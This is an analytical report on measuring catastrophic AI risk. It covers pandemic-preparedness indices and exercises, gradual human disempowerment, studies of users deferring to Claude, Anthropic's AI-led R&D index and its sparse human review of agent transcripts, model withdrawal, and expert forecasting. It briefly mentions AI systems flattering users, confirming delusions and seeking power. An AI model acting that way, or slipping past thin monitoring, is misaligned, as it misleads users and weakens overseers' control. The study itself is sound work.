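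The recovery figures made this result look worse for the index than it was. New Zealand's recovery rate came out at 124%, which is impossible. The rates for the United Kingdom and the Netherlands were below 1%, probably because those countries recorded few recoveries. These rates counted for a quarter of the final ranking and helped put New Zealand at the top and the other two countries at the bottom.

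Deaths alone also seemed to count against the index. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared deaths per million up to July 1, 2020 with the index and with the World Health Organization's (WHO) separate assessment. Higher scores went with slightly more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO's assessment. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so checking one against the other would have been reassuring even if both had the same faults.

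### Counting the dead fairly

Countries that score well on the index tend to be rich. They have older populations, and COVID-19 was much deadlier for old people. They also record deaths more completely. An early comparison of reported deaths could therefore make good preparation look harmful.

The result also depended on the date of the comparison. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared scores with deaths per person in the United Kingdom and the larger countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, as one would expect if preparation saved lives. Vaccines had arrived by then, which may explain part of the change.

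Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both age and missing deaths in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, for 2020 and 2021. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

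mortality ratio = excess deaths / sum over age groups of (American death rate × country's population in that group)

Suppose the American rate is 1% for people over 65 and 0.05% for everyone else. Two countries have 10 million people each, and each has 15,000 excess deaths. In the older country, 20% of people are over 65, so we would expect 24,000 deaths, and the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.63. In the younger country, only 5% are over 65, so we would expect 9,750 deaths, and the ratio is 1.54. By this measure, the older country did more than twice as well, even though the same share of its people died. If the older country had reported all its deaths and the younger one only 5,000, a comparison of reported deaths would have made the younger country look three times as safe.

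Before the correction for age, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, small enough to be chance. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure. When Ledesma and colleagues also allowed for income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a drop of 0.21 in the ratio of actual to predicted excess deaths. The population-weighted average ratio was 1.79.

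A correlation of −0.39 is useful but weak. If both measures followed a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen countries would have the lower mortality ratio about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Another study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared countries' death rates 300 days after their first reported case, adjusting for income. Each extra 10% on the index was associated with reported death rates that were 3% higher. Death rates were 7% lower after correcting for missing deaths, and 10% lower after also correcting for age. Only the last result was statistically significant, and only barely. Some countries looked worse because they kept better records, just as some airlines report more incidents because their pilots are more open.

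Ledesma and colleagues' result also depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. They found a relation between the index and deaths using figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but it disappeared when they used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. Many countries do not register every death, so all three organisations fill the gaps with models. The WHO and *Economist* models rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which could bring back the problem of missing deaths. But the institute's model could also be wrong about countries with poor records, and those countries tend to score badly on the index.

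The study was not fully independent either. According to the GHS Index website, some of its authors work for NTI, which helped produce the index. The result may still be right, but this connection makes confirmation by other researchers more valuable.

A briefing by PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, offers some confirmation. Higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality after correcting for age, except among islands, where there was no meaningful relation. New Zealand, Iceland and Australia had some of the lowest mortality ratios among rich countries, although their 2019 scores ranged from 46 to 76. Islands can keep a virus out by closing their borders, which may matter more than their other preparations.

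This is a problem for the trial of the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which took many of its biological risk figures from the index. Australia did well against COVID-19 and scores well on the index, but across islands in general, scores did not predict how well they would do. Closing a border would also do little to stop a cyberattack.

### Resources that go unused

The United States ranked first on the index, but even on the measure most favourable to the index, it had only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blame policies that varied between states, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages that may have made people less willing to follow advice. The country had plenty of laboratories and scientists but struggled to coordinate them.

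A simple model shows how this can distort a ranking. Suppose a country's protection is its capacity multiplied by the share it uses. A country with a capacity of 80 that uses 40% of it has a protection of 32, while one with a capacity of 50 that uses 90% has a protection of 45. Ranking them by capacity would put the less protected country first. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* treats the index as a measure of the capacity countries had before the pandemic, separate from how they responded.

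Some parts of the index come closer to measuring use. The "risk environment" category, which covers social, political and economic conditions, predicted deaths best. Its correlation with the mortality ratio was −0.59. By the same calculation, the country with the better score would have the lower mortality ratio in about 70% of pairs. Within this category, the correlation for government effectiveness was −0.60. Emergency response operations, which sound much more relevant, had a correlation of only −0.03. Risk environment was also the only category that still predicted fewer deaths with the other two sets of estimates.

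This evidence suggests that someone assessing a country's readiness for AI should look beyond the number of AI specialists and emergency plans. A government that can't carry out ordinary decisions will probably struggle to carry out an emergency plan. The evidence does not prove that effective government saved lives, because countries with effective governments differ from others in many ways besides income.

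### Crimson Contagion

Exercises test whether people can use what they have. In a tabletop exercise, officials discuss what they would do in a crisis. In a functional exercise, they open their emergency centres, request supplies and make decisions as though the crisis were real, while the organisers play everyone else.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a functional exercise called Crimson Contagion from August 13 to 16, 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, tourists caught a new kind of flu in China and carried it around the world. The exercise started at the point in the scenario 47 days after the first American case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

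Many of the weaknesses listed in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) caused trouble within months.

| What the exercise found in 2019 | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to give other departments tasks | In March, the White House moved the lead role to FEMA, the federal disaster agency |
| HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately | An $8.3 billion package became law on March 6, 46 days after the first confirmed American case |
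| The country could not make enough masks, needles or medicines, and imports would not fill the gap | Hospitals ran short of masks, and states bid against one another for supplies |
| States closed schools at different times, which caused confusion | States again closed schools on different dates |
| Officials were unsure whether the main disaster law covered a pandemic | The president declared an emergency under that law on March 13 |

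The legal doubt was fairly easy to resolve once the president acted, but the shortages were much harder to fix because a declaration could not by itself add factories to make masks.

For the United States, the exercise was a far better guide than the index. In October 2019, the index ranked the country second in the world for rapid response. That same month, a draft report on the Crimson Contagion exercise described the government as underfunded, poorly prepared and badly coordinated, according to *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Uganda.

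HuffPost, summarising the same reporting, wrote that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons, but the administration had little time. A leading indicator is useful only if it gives people enough time to fix the problems it finds. HHS finished its report in January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case, and even a government that acted at once could not have rebuilt its medical supply chains by March.

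But the government had received similar warnings long before. HHS says it planned the exercises because of problems in its responses to the 2009 flu pandemic, Ebola and Zika. The government had therefore had up to ten years to settle who would lead the response to an epidemic and how to pay for it, and the exercise showed again that it had not.

Individual officials may have learned more than the government did. In CNA's *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, state officials describe how the exercise shaped New Mexico's response. Government Technology reports that dozens of people from Connecticut's health department took part, and that many of them later led the state's work on COVID-19. These accounts are plausible, but people who have spent months on an exercise are likely to think it was worthwhile. Comparing death rates in the 12 participating states with those elsewhere would not reliably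 show whether the exercise helped, because the participants included New York, Massachusetts and Connecticut, which the virus hit early and hard, before doctors knew how to treat it.

### Exercises for an AI crisis

In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises with other agencies and companies on AI security incidents. In January 2025, it published a playbook to help them voluntarily share information about such incidents. Exercises like these can reveal confusion over who should tell whom, but they share several weaknesses with Crimson Contagion.

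The first weakness of such an exercise is that its script may differ from the real crisis. The flu in Crimson Contagion responded to some existing antiviral drugs, and the government had a stockpiled vaccine that was partly useful as a first dose. Neither was available for COVID-19 in early 2020. The exercise also began on day 47, so it skipped the weeks when a quick response could have done most to slow the spread. An AI scenario written in 2024 could easily have missed anything like the attack on Hugging Face, and rules written at the time of GPT-4 might have missed it too.

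Exercises also happen too rarely to show that a response is reliable. The formula used earlier for years without a catastrophe also applies to drills. If officials succeed in one drill, their chance of failing the next could still be as high as 95%. They would need 29 successes in a row to bring that upper limit below 10%, assuming that the drills were independent and equally hard. A single failure is much more informative than a success because it can expose a missing phone number or a gap in the law, so exercises are better at finding weaknesses than at proving that none remain.

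Organisers may also prefer scenarios that their own organisation can handle, particularly if the results will be published as a score. They can also hold an exercise without learning from it. In Ledesma and colleagues' study, countries that did better on the indicator for exercising response plans did not have clearly lower mortality. The estimate was too uncertain to show that exercises are useless, but it gives no reason to reward a country merely for holding them.

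Real incidents can serve as unplanned exercises. The Australian trial of the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework noted that the country had a 24-hour national centre for cyber emergencies. Yet OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach was delayed inside the government. Australia's capacity to respond quickly did not ensure that the right people heard about the breach in time.

A simple drill could test that link. An AI developer could send a government a mock warning once a week, at an unannounced hour, and time how long it took to reach someone with the power to act. Unlike a four-day exercise with 12 states, this would produce 29 results in about seven months. The drill would test only one part of the response, but it would show whether a warning could get through before a real emergency.

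## Measures of human control and reversibility

A warning is useful only if the people who receive it can still change what happens. They could lose that power while their society grew richer and safer, and the usual measures of progress would not show the loss. Some researchers have therefore proposed ways to measure human influence directly. One can also check whether people could take back a decision they have handed to AI.

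### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. All three serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea spreads only if people repeat it. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who may refuse an order.

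AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people. If it does most work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff will lose business to those that do not, and governments will face similar pressure from rival countries. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies then has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their people.

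Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody is poor, but citizens now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer relies on their work or taxes. The companies can also spend profits lobbying for rules that let them automate more.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live well but have less say over what the economy produces and what the government does. Growth might be fast, crime low and public services efficient. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment.

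### Objections to the argument

If everyone had a capable AI adviser that served their interests, people might notice that they were losing control and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to speak for people. But good advice does not remove the pressure to compete. A manager whose adviser correctly predicts that the company will fail unless it automates will probably automate. The advisers would have to help rival companies and countries reach agreements, as well as help each one do well.

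People might also keep their influence through what they own. Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians court their votes and many of them live on investments. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a strong position. Crafts's figures for the fall in landowners' share of British income fit this account, though that decline took most of a century and left many landowners comfortable. Retired people are also an imperfect comparison, because their governments still need younger people to work.

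The evidence on oil is mixed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did start to hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. Norway has remained democratic, but it was a democracy before it found oil. A country's institutions when the money arrives may matter a great deal, so disempowerment may be less inevitable than the argument can make it seem.

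Another problem is that prosperity fits both the theory and its opposite, so supporters need to name observations that would count against the theory. For example, suppose labour's share of income fell sharply in several countries over a decade, but voters there still raised taxes on AI companies and restricted what they did. The theory would then look considerably weaker, because people would have kept their influence after losing much of their economic importance.

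### Economic, cultural and political metrics

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence in each of the three systems. Most of their metrics would also respond to changes unrelated to disempowerment.

| Metric | Do data exist? | Innocent change that would also move it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Yes, in most rich countries | Higher housing rents |
| AI's share of national income | No official figures | A change in the price of AI |
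| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Scattered surveys | A broader definition of "major" |
| Spending by AI without supervision | No overall figure | More automatic reordering of stock |
| Wealth of AI-heavy industries compared with others | Yes | A stock-market boom |
| Share of popular content made by AI | Samples, using unreliable detectors | People using AI to translate their own work |
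| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Surveys and company studies | People becoming readier to admit to them |
| How ideas and habits spread | Scattered studies | Any popular new medium |
| AI's ability to influence people | Experiments, mainly on persuasion | AI giving more accurate information |
| Complexity of laws | Yes, the texts are public | Laws that spell out more exceptions |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Partial, with much of it secret | Governments disclosing more |
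| Whether elections and protests still change policy | Yes, but researchers dispute what they show | Governments doing what voters already want |

Labour's share of income has the best data. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be striking. But estimates depend on the method used. Allen's and Crafts's estimates for Britain in 1860 differ by 16 percentage points. Labour's share also measures who gets the income rather than who makes the decisions.

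AI's share of income could fall even as companies come to rely on AI far more. Suppose AI services account for 2% of an economy. If companies then use ten times as much AI but its price falls to a twentieth, spending on it drops to 1%. The complexity of laws could also mislead, since AI might write short, clear laws and then make all the difficult decisions about how to apply them.

AI companies have some data on how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September 2025 that 77% of business uses through the company's programming interface were automation, meaning that people handed a task over rather than working on it with the AI, compared with about 50% of uses on its chat website. A newer edition also measures how much autonomy users give Anthropic's model, Claude. These figures are useful for following one company's customers over time. But businesses often choose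 the programming interface because they want to automate something, and handing over ten thousand product descriptions for translation takes little influence away from anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point. A thermometer maker can check a new instrument in freezing and boiling water, but nobody has a society known to be fully under its people's control, or one that AI has disempowered, in which to check these metrics. Asking people whether they are satisfied would not solve the problem, because culture shapes what they want, and AI may increasingly shape culture.

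Political scientists disagree about how much influence citizens had over policy even before AI. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with opinion polls, and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the preferences of the rich and of interest groups were taken into account. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the policies, and that when they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more often. If researchers cannot agree on how much influence voters had around 1990, they will find it hard to say how much voters have lost to AI. Changes measured in the same way every year would still be informative, even without agreement on the starting level.

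### Conversations in which people defer to AI

Researchers can observe more directly how individuals use AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website from one week in December 2025. In the paper, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

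Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. A small Claude model first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. "Reality distortion" is severe if the AI confirms a delusion or makes things up. "Value judgement distortion" is severe if a user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI, and "action distortion" is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

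Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest, with about 8% showing moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. Others came to believe in conspiracies against them, and most of these users expressed no regret.

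The ratings are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Small errors also matter when cases are so rare. The rate for reality distortion implies about 1,140 severe conversations in the sample. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, about 500 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. The model could also have missed cases, and the first filter discarded about 10% of the conversations that should have gone through.

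Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. But the rise took months, so the release alone probably does not explain it.

Part of the rise could come from changes in who gives feedback. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are worrying and 600 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to 7.1% even though the number of worrying conversations stays at 50. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. A shift towards riskier topics cannot explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose within those topics.

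Users gave a thumbs up to the flagged conversations more often than to others. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on the AI's value judgements or advice, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether people remain in control, and a company that trained its models to maximise it might make them more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts and a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer. Choosing answers that it scored highly neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers much.

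The study measures risks to individuals and was not designed to measure society's loss of control. To protect privacy, the researchers looked at single conversations, so they could not follow people's lives. If a government ignored citizens who understood a policy and voted according to their own values, the study would record no disempowerment. It could record disempowerment if thousands of people took bad romantic advice from a chatbot, even if their parliament kept full control of AI. The count of severe cases would also miss a slight push in the same direction across millions of ordinary conversations, which could matter more in an election.

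Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two could be connected. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but their work reflects the people's values less well, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. Testing this would require following organisations over years.

### AI-led research at Anthropic

Delegation is especially important to track in AI research, because AI that designs its successors influences all the systems that follow. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person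 supervises.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. At least 90% of the work was at or above level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5. The company based the index on internal records, including Slack messages.

The main weakness is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A rater that was equally generous in both months would not by itself explain the rise. Any wrong "leads" labels in February covered less than 1% of the work, so a larger error in August would need another cause, such as a change in the rater or in how staff and agents wrote up their work.

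Outsiders could check this by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's answers. With 400 tasks, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, small enough to tell 26% from 10%. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics. Surveying staff is an alternative, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns an earlier Anthropic report, cites evidence that answers to such surveys are hard to calibrate. It also criticizes that report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. The new index is better in this respect because it tracks partial automation.

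Even an accurate index would measure only how much work AI leads, and "supervises" could mean anything from checking every step to glancing at the result. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reached a person. Business Today puts the flagging rate at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. The second system therefore sent people about one transcript in every one to two million.

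That may be enough if the automatic monitors work well. But it means human control of this research depends largely on other AI systems, and people seldom see what those systems miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's software work. A company in that position has a strong incentive to review less. The number of errors reviewers catch per hundred changes and the time they spend on each change would measure control better than the share of work AI leads.

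### Withdrawal and human fallback

High reliance on AI is less dangerous if people can end it. A change is reversible if they can undo it in the time available without too much harm or expense. Collingridge's criteria help to predict reversibility, but once a system is in use, observers can check some aspects of it directly. They can measure how long it takes to withdraw the system, check whether people have practised working without it, test which skills people have kept, and find out whether the developer can recall what it released.

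Combining these measures into one score would be a mistake, because a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another. For example, a hospital that can switch off its AI within a minute is no safer if nobody on duty can read the scans without it.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and within days the company began restoring the previous version. Withdrawal was harder that August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users were attached to the old model and protested, and OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to it again. Both changes were technically easy, but people's dependence on GPT-4o limited what the company was willing to do in the second case. A useful record of withdrawal times would therefore include both completed and abandoned attempts.

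Fallback capacity also has to last as long as the outage. Suppose a hospital receives 100 scans a day and can read 110 with AI but only 70 without it. A ten-day outage creates a backlog of 300 scans. When the AI returns, the hospital can clear only ten extra scans a day, so it needs another month to catch up. A one-hour drill would not expose this problem. Working without AI for a whole shift every few months would give a better estimate of how many scans staff can read unaided, and would show whether they still knew what to do.

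### Skills kept and lost

The best-known evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, which began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

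The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but lost skill is not the only possible cause. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, or to examination with AI in the second. Critics also pointed out that total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier and more tired. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. This suggests that something besides skill had changed, perhaps the patients or the workload.

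A stronger study would choose AI-free days at random and include centres that never adopted AI. It would also need about 820 examinations in each period to detect a fall from 28% to 22% with 80% reliability. A doctor who did ten AI-free colonoscopies a week would need more than a year and a half to do that many, so nobody could quickly tell whether that doctor's skill had declined, and hospitals would have to combine their results.

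Losing a skill does not always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but are just as able to go where they want with satellite navigation. However, a skill that an individual can do without may still be an important fallback for everyone. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack satellite signals. The Academy could bring the training back because there were still people and books to teach from.

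Skills also matter for supervising AI while it is working. A doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas is less likely to notice one that the AI has missed, so tests of unaided skill are most valuable for the people whose job is to catch AI's mistakes. The number of people who can still teach the skill is also worth tracking, since it limits how fast others could relearn it.

### Releases that nobody can recall

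Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, because people can copy and rename the file and run it offline. The developer does not know who has copies and cannot switch them off, and criminals who find the model useful do not want it repaired. Cars are easier to recall because the authorities know who owns them and most owners want the repair.

A company cannot fully recall a model once copies of its weights have spread. In early 2023, Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model on request, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta had some copies taken down, but it could not remove those on people's own computers. The same would be true of stolen weights, so even a company that never releases its weights cannot be sure it will be able to recall its models.

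Since nobody can undo such a release, defenders have to prepare before it happens. They can use the adaptation buffer, the delay before a new capability becomes widely available. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, popularised the idea in 2025. She argued that governments cannot keep a capability rare for long and should use the delay to build defences.

Epoch AI has estimated that models with published weights trail the best closed ones by about four months. Suppose a closed model becomes the first to reliably find serious flaws in hospital software, and an open model can do the same four months later. Hospitals then have four months to find and fix the flaws, or three if the developer takes a month to recognise the ability and warn them. Three months might be enough to repair software with the closed model's help, but not to replace old medical equipment or build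 a vaccine factory.

Four months is an average for general ability, and a particular dangerous skill might spread faster or more slowly. The buffer may also be longer than the gap between public releases, because developers have their best models for some time before releasing them. Defenders benefit from that extra time only if the developer tells them what the model can do or lets them use it. An open model may need expensive hardware at first, so some attackers would have to wait longer.

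The gap in test scores between the best closed and open models is a poor measure of how many months the open models are behind. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in a popular ranking in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. This increase does not necessarily mean that defenders have more time, because the gap in scores also widens when the leading models improve faster. If the best score rises by one point a month, an open model four months behind trails by four points. If it rises by two points a month, the same four-month lag produces an eight-point gap, and defenders have gained no time.

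### Influence that people cannot restore

People who have little influence over a system today may still be able to regain that influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, because people may still have the right to decide, an alternative to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

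Most of the metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose measure how much influence people have, not whether they could get it back. Two countries might let AI make the same share of their welfare decisions. In one, the ministry keeps trained staff, its own records and a legal right to cancel the contract. In the other, the staff have left and only the AI supplier understands the rules. The metrics would be the same for both countries, but only the first could easily return those decisions to people.

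*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how the first country might turn into the second. Governments keep moving money and experts to the latest visible crisis, so they lose the people who could plan ahead or challenge AI's decisions. Eventually, rebuilding that expertise costs more than any institution is willing to pay. In Sahoo's simulations, this happens after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions rather than from data, so they are not forecasts. But a government could estimate each year what it would cost to replace the staff it has lost.

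Attempts to reverse decisions provide the most direct evidence of whether people still can. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school exams, England used a statistical algorithm to set pupils' final grades. It lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers had recommended. Pupils protested, and the government dropped the algorithm four days after publishing the results and used the teachers' grades instead. The harm was obvious, a minister had the authority to reverse the decision, and schools had already submitted their own grades. If the government had stopped asking teachers for grades years earlier, the minister would still have had the authority to drop the algorithm, but no teachers' grades to use instead.

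## Forecasts and expert judgement

Measures of how fast AI is spreading, how often it fails and how easily people could switch it off do not by themselves show how likely a disaster is. Because there is no record of similar transitions, researchers have turned to forecasters. They ask them how likely a catastrophe is, which nearer-term events would change that estimate, and by how much. Researchers can use the answers to score each indicator before anyone has to rely on it.

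### Conditional trees

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and other large risks, along with three "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change this probability, usually one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

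The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, most of them precise enough to settle later. One is whether an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" will occur by 2030. An event would count if AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election, or limited internet access for more than 10% of its people for three months. Freezing assets or restricting movement on a similar scale would also count.

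Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question, then around 20 minutes on each one that passed this filter. The filter was unreliable. The question that eventually scored highest with this group had failed it, and the researchers added it back later, so the discarded questions may include better ones. Eleven experts each rated three or six questions. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from public forecasting sites for comparison.

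### Value of information

A question is valuable if its answer is likely to change a forecaster's estimate substantially. A question about an alarming event may have little value if the event almost certainly won't happen, and so may a question about a likely event that would hardly change the estimate. McCaslin and colleagues combined an event's probability and its effect on the estimate in a measure called value of information.

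Let *r* be the forecaster's present estimate of the risk and *q* the probability of the event. The estimate would change to *r*₁ if the event happened and to *r*₀ if it did not. The value of information is

*q* · *D*(*r*₁, *r*) + (1 − *q*) · *D*(*r*₀, *r*)

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new estimate *a* is from an old estimate *b*:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

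Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but would raise that estimate to 30% if an event with a 20% probability happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The first change has a divergence of 0.222 bits and the second 0.024 bits, where a bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The value of information is the average of the two divergences weighted by their probabilities, 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, or 0.064 bits.

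The most valuable answer possible would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. Its value is the forecaster's entire present uncertainty,

*r* log₂(1/*r*) + (1 − *r*) log₂(1/(1 − *r*))

which is 0.469 bits when the risk is 10%. The event is therefore worth 13.6% of the maximum. Its likelihood ratio is about 3.9, since these estimates imply that it would happen in 60% of the cases that end in catastrophe and 16% of the others. By contrast, an event as likely as not that would move the risk only to 11% or 9% is worth just 0.2% of the maximum.

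The forecaster's estimates also have to be consistent. The two revised risks, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present risk. They do here, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often broke such rules at first, for instance by rating the event and extinction together as more likely than extinction alone.

### Which events scored well

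The table shows average scores as a share of the maximum possible value. A dash means that the experts did not rate the question.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | – |
| Administrative disempowerment warning shot | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
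| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned (reliably acting as people intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
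| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence (best of the popular questions) | 2027 | 0.28% | – |
| US donations collapse, or corruption or autocracy rises dramatically | 2050 | 0.26% | 0.25% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated in detail scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions scored on average nine times as high as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Users of forecasting sites mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake, so this difference is not a failing of the sites.

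Individual scores are much less reliable. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% for administrative disempowerment. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Those answers give a score of 25%, while the other seven people averaged about 0.5%. The 6.34% also depends heavily on one strong opinion. With so few people, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions with similar deadlines.

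Even if the superforecasters' top score is right, that indicator would leave almost 94% of the uncertainty in place, and it would be triggered only after a million people had died. The experts' best indicators would also come late. Their questions for 2030 scored 0.63% on average, compared with 5.9% for those between 2050 and 2070, so they expected to learn little by 2030 about a risk of extinction that they put at 17% on average.

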